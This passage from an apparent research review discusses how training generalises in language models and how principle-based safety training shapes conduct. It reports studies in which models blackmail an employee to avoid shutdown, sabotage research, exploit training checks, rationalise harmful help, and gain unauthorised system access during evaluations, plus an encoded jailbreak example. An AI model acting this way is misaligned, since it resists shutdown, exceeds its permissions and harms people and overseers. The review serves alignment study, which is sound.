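Reinforcement learning can therefore help or harm performance on a new task, depending on which strategies the task needs. SFT is riskier because the model keeps only the strategies its demonstrators happened to use. More varied demonstrations reduce the risk, which is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that larger datasets help.

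The theory simplifies a great deal. It assumes that training can't add new strategies, that the model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed, and that the training problems don't overlap in that representation. The formula also describes the end of a very long training run with a tiny KL penalty, and real runs stop well before this limit. Without any penalty, the theory predicts that the model would settle entirely on A, the rewarded strategy it is most likely to use, and would then do no better than the SFT model when only B and C work.

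Cheng and colleagues found direct evidence for the theory using 240 questions, mostly in mathematics, science and coding. For each question, they sampled 16 answers from Qwen before reinforcement learning and 16 after, then had a language model group the answers by main idea. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one coding problem, eight of the original answers used binary search (which repeatedly halves the range of possible positions) and the rest used two other methods. After training, all 16 used binary search.

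The theory predicts this narrowing, but observing it doesn't test the theory's account of transfer. To test that, researchers would have to identify the strategies a new task needs and predict the change in score before training. Otherwise, either a gain or a loss on almost any test can fit the theory.

### New abilities or more frequent old ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning may only change how often a model uses strategies it already has, without teaching it anything new. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the dispute, trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts at each problem but solved fewer problems when both had many attempts. If training had given the models new abilities, they should have kept their lead with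 more attempts.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that the comparison between a model before and after training can change if success requires correct reasoning as well as the right answer. This requirement matters most when the model gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

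Cheng and colleagues measured pass@1024 directly and got mixed results. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen's pass@1 roughly doubled on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83% on AIME 2024 and rose from 77% to 83% on AIME 2025. Neither change is strong evidence, because each is a difference of only two questions. On the two AIME 2024 questions that the trained model lost, the base model had answered one correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, which could easily be luck.

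BoxNet, a test of planning how to move boxes, provides better evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen's pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's rose from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, fell. On one problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards.

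But even this doesn't prove that Gemma learned a new strategy. Suppose the strategies that training favours have a combined probability of 1% on some hard problem, and the only one that works has a probability of 0.01%. Under the formula above, reinforcement learning raises the working strategy's probability to $0.0001/0.01 = 1\%$. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, although the model already had the strategy before training.

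Comparing strategies doesn't settle the matter either. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained Qwen model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. But a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time. A second batch of base model answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first.

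A language model gives some probability to nearly every text, so whether an ability is "new" is partly a matter of definition. A strategy that almost never appears is useless to someone who can make only a few attempts, so making it common is a real gain. The distinction between a new ability and a rare one matters more when deciding how to use computation. If a base model finds a solution once in a hundred attempts and a check can identify it, taking more samples may be an alternative to training. If the model finds the solution once in a million attempts, neither sampling nor ordinary reinforcement learning is likely to help.

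### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The best-supported part of the 2025 claim concerns the abilities a model keeps. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal examined this in *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* (2025). Howard Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of reinforcement learning's advantage in forgetting less to training on the model's own text.

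This explanation fits how the two methods work. Reinforcement learning can often raise the reward with small adjustments to answers the model already gives, whereas SFT on someone else's text also changes habits of phrasing that affect every other task. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that on instruction-following prompts unrelated to the mathematical training, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without reasoning traces.

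Small changes can still be harmful. One of the tool-use tests asked for five facts about axolotls. The base model made a single correct call to the right tool. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen made the same call but then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the test marked it wrong. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's score on programming contests from 21.0% to 23.6%. Adding coding problems raised it to 30.2% but lowered the tool-use score a little further.

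Training on the model's own text isn't sufficient for good transfer either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information corrects the model's own attempts, and reports that GRPO transferred well between subjects. Ordinary self-distillation transferred less well than a version that corrects only what follows the first error in an answer. This suggests that correcting more than necessary can damage what the model already does well, even when it trains on its own text.

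Training on reasoning can weaken a model's ability to refuse dangerous requests. After SFT on long mathematical traces, the models that Ren and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests more often. They often began with a warning, justified helping as being "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Such rationalisations appeared in 67% of responses, compared with 6% before training and 31% after training on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. Reinforcement learning weakened refusal less than SFT in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, lowering Qwen's score on one refusal test from 74% to 66%, compared with 25% after SFT.

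### From checkable answers to open-ended work

Most of the tests above have answers that a program can check, even when the subject is new, so better performance on them is weak evidence that a model trained on mathematics will give better advice or write better essays. Mendes and colleagues' science test of DAIL has the same limitation and showed little change.

Ren and colleagues come closest to testing the harder kind of transfer. They used a reward model to score answers to the general requests in AlpacaEval. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 0.53 before training and 1.42 after SFT on mathematical solutions with long reasoning traces. It scored 2.11 when trained on the step-by-step solutions without the traces. The traces helped far more on hard reasoning tests, but the clear final explanations seem to have helped more with ordinary requests. Because the scores come from a reward model, they indicate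 that the answers became more appealing, not necessarily more accurate.

Other comparisons suggest that skill on checkable problems doesn't by itself produce good open-ended answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero nearly matched the finished R1 in competition mathematics but did far worse on AlpacaEval 2.0. The models trained on mathematics that Bhaskar and colleagues tested did worse at chat and creative writing than models trained with a preference reward. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the training criterion.

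Researchers know much less about transfer in the other direction, from preference training to checkable work. The experiments behind the slogan, and most of the replies to it, compare demonstrations with automatic checks. Olmo 3 improved in coding and mathematics after training on pairs of answers, but people did not judge those pairs. Researchers could test this more directly by training a model only on people's preferences about chat and then measuring its mathematics, coding and medical reasoning.

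## Does trained conduct carry over to new situations?

Developers can't anticipate every situation a released model will face, so its honesty and caution, like its reasoning skill, have to carry over to situations that training didn't cover.

Examples of good behaviour don't specify the reason for it. Suppose every training conversation about a rash ends with the assistant advising the patient to see a doctor. A model could learn that rashes need a doctor, that medical questions call for a disclaimer, or that an assistant should admit when an answer depends on an examination it can't perform. All three lessons fit the examples, but if an engineer describes a rattling pump, only the third gives the model a reason to ask for an inspection before naming the fault.

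Supporters of training on written principles want to teach the model the reason along with the behaviour. Developers write down how the model should act, and often why, in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. People can read and criticise this document, unlike the weights of a reward model. The approach assumes that the principles are right, that the model applies them as intended, and that it acts on the reasons it learns to give.

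### From Constitutional AI to deliberative alignment

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The method keeps the pairwise comparisons of preference training, but a language model makes them, using written principles to decide which answer is better. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that the principles are used only to produce labels. The model being trained learns from the labels without the text of the principles, so it has to infer the principles from many examples.

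OpenAI's alternative, deliberative alignment, trains a reasoning model to recall the company's safety policies and apply them before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums it up as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace. Training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, the model receives the relevant part of the policy and writes a trace and an answer. The traces therefore refer to the policy. A reward model that can also see the policy filters the results.
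3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining traces and answers.
4. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, and the same reward model, again with access to the policy, scores its attempts.

If $s$ is the policy text for prompt $x$, $z$ is the trace and $y$ is the answer, the loss in the third step (leaving out the filter) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s,x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big]$$

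The policy text affects what the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ generates, but the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, doesn't receive it. To predict a trace that cites the policy, $\pi_\theta$ has to learn the policy's content. No person writes the traces or answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning trace, the model decodes the request, identifies the encoding as a probable attempt to get around the policy, and applies the rule against helping people break the law. It then refuses. A model trained only on refusals of plainly worded requests might not have connected them with this one.

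OpenAI compared o1, a model it trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On public tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) better than the others, without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to safety problems unlike those in training. But these models differ in many ways. OpenAI partly blames earlier failures on models having to answer without time to reason, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that time from the benefit of knowing the policy.

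Other developers have adapted the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains a weaker model on traces written by a stronger reasoning model. Larger teacher models showed stronger safety capability on the training prompts. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates training data directly from a company's policy document, so that developers can quickly adapt an existing model when the policy changes.

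### Teaching Claude why

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learned from company emails that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models in this role blackmailed him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety training was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas gave it tools and let it act. They think that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

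In the first experiment, Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a temptation similar to those in the tests and did not give in. Average misconduct on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, probably because its scores were unreliable for such situations.

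For the next version, Kutasov and colleagues changed the responses by instructing the model that wrote them to think carefully about its role, act transparently and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, much as OpenAI removes its policy text. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it now explained its ethical reasons more often. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the training set from roughly 30 million tokens to 85 million. Both versions demonstrated the same choice, so this is good evidence that the explanations mattered, although the instructions could also have improved the responses in other ways.

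In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. Claude drafted each reply, reviewed it against the relevant section of its constitution and rewrote it. Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of cases similar to the test. Misconduct was still 19% after training on replies without the final rewrite, so conversations about ethical dilemmas did little by themselves.

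The model's reasoning also changed. Models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and prioritized their assigned goal. After the advice training, a model in the same scenario considered five options and concluded that the company's decision to shut it down was legitimate.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Before training it to chat, they trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, all written by language models. Training on a large set of these texts reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

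Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was aimed at blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's reasons and feelings. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health contributed, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

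A simpler change was to add descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the dilemmas improved slightly faster during reinforcement learning. Part of the original problem may therefore have been that any situation with tools was unfamiliar.

### Which gains reached separate audits

Anthropic also runs an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct, and training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can hide a problem without solving it.

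The advice training carried over to the audit, where it gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models compared. Training on constitution documents, followed by good examples of conduct, improved every measure on a lighter version of the audit, and the gain persisted through later reinforcement learning. The evidence that story training carries over comes mainly from the dilemmas, which were at least very different from the stories.

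Anthropic wrote the constitution, built the tests and ran the audit, so other developers may not get the same results. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. They consider the methods a supplement to good reinforcement learning.

### The same examples with different explanations

Two models can learn different values from identical examples if they were first trained on different explanations of the behavior in those examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy was trained on documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed it to a preference for American things. Both were then trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example,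 cream cheese to Brie.

Afterwards, the first copy favoured more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects appeared in the conversations about cheese.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, helps explain why. If $A$ and $B$ are two explanations of the examples $D$, then

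$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

When both explanations predict the examples equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the examples don't change the odds. If a learner starts out thinking affordability is nine times as likely an explanation as patriotism, 10,000 more remarks about cheese will leave the odds at nine to one. The documents seem to have worked like the starting odds, though training a neural network isn't exactly Bayesian updating.

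Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem by writing a specification that explains why an AI shouldn't cling to its own existence or goals. The specification draws partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations that followed it. In the test, each model played a company's email agent that came across information that it might be replaced. It then had an opportunity to prevent this by causing harm.

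| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning traces, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The comparison with deliberative alignment covers only its supervised stage, not the reinforcement learning that OpenAI adds. Training on reasoning traces alone, with up to 80,000 conversations, also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero, so for that model the documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed, by a factor of about ten.

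The models had trained on single exchanges without tools, so the test's setting was new to them, but the specification dealt directly with the moral question, self-preservation. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with constitution documents required models to generalize further, because Claude's constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios.

### Good conduct learned in one field

Training can also improve conduct in new situations without teaching the model any written principles. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI generated realistic conversations and used them to reward a model for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good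 response. In one evaluation example, a user who was stopping a benzodiazepine, a sedative, at home asked only for calming films. The trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, while the comparison model only listed films.

These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture. The comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

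In a stricter experiment, a model trained only on conversations about health beat its comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of exploiting checks in coding. On one coding test, its score for avoiding such exploits rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, though misconduct remained common. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, improved on health tests. Overlap between the training and test fields therefore can't explain all the gains.

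Jagadeesh and colleagues also used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The gains therefore depended on what training rewarded, not just on exposure to difficult conversations.

Despite these results, good conduct may not be a single quality. When the team compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different tests of conduct had an average rank correlation of only about 0.11. A model that does well on one test may therefore do badly on another, so developers need many kinds of test.

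The trained model also did better on tests of covert behaviour from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One test measured deceptive use of tools, which the training hadn't specifically targeted. Results on such tests are hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published its dilemmas, so the models couldn't have learned about them in pretraining. The models could still have identified such a contrived situation as a test.

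### Bad conduct learned in one field

Misconduct can spread in the same way. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, a narrow kind of bad behaviour, made it misbehave in unrelated situations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a related effect in models that had learned to exploit the checks used in training, so a flawed check can cause harm beyond an inflated score. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the unrelated misconduct across this research has included harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research.

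One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and training it to do one harmful thing makes it more likely to act as a harmful character in other situations too. Kutasov and colleagues' stories rely on the same idea to make a good character more likely.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on the beneficial traits limits the spread. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had already been through this training and one that had not yet. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

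| Test | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional medical questions (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model with the earlier training. The other model had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from the traits themselves. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a long run of any reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

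A separate test with better-matched models used instructions instead of fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the model with standard reinforcement learning, and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model trained on beneficial traits. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt asked for careful medical advice, so training on beneficial traits hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

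### Failures outside the experiments

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience, not measurement, and a team that investigates misbehaving models will see more failures than successes. But the team had access to Anthropic's newest models and was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*.

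The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that only some training carried over to distant tests, and their best methods came from trying many versions of the data. An average developer, or Anthropic on a new problem, may not find a version that works.

Several incidents in 2026 support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. All the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for these tests.

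Anthropic blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness resembles the failure in the blackmail tests, where a model also used harmful means to reach its goal. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5. Evidently, a model can score near zero in fictional dilemmas and still fail to show restraint in cybersecurity work.

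### Principles that are wrong, incomplete or misapplied

If training on principles works, a mistake in the principles can carry over to new situations as widely as good conduct does. In the cheese experiment, documents about food preferences were enough to shift a model's political opinions. Developers might notice such a shift if they look for it, but they would not see it in the cheese conversations.

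A policy can also fail to cover a situation the model faces. Zvi's *On Deliberative Alignment* describes the method as telling a model its policies and having it think about whether to comply with a request. This suits dangerous requests from users, but in the blackmail tests nobody asks for anything harmful. The incentive to do harm comes from the model's own task, so a policy about which requests to refuse would give the model little guidance.

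Even a relevant rule can fail if the model finds a convenient reading of it. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added the reasons behind the rules, and the third, which was about as long as the second, instead added many more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the first specification.

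Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. With Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20% for the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. With Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Anthropic diagnosed motivated reasoning in its 2026 incidents, which suggests that the problem persists in far more capable models. Ren and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on mathematical traces, which called harmful answers educational.

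### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model fine-tuned on traces that cite a policy could learn to mention the right rule but still decide for other reasons, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers misstated why they chose their stockings. If so, the reasons it gives would poorly predict what it would do in a new situation.

Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that models do more than recite their constitution. Models that remembered more of it also answered open-ended questions more in line with it and blackmailed less often. But training on more documents could have caused each of these improvements separately. The models also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". This gap remained even in Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can know the character described in its constitution without fully adopting it.

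Newer models make the problem harder to study. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, a trace that cites the right principle becomes weaker evidence that the principle guided the decision.

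Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the reasons a model learns and checking whether its conduct changes. In the cheese experiment, which did this, each model's preferences followed the explanation it had read. This shows that explanations in training can influence later choices, but not that the reasons a model writes before a particular choice caused that choice. To test that, researchers could edit the written reasons just before the model acts, as MIRI planned to do with its annotated stories.
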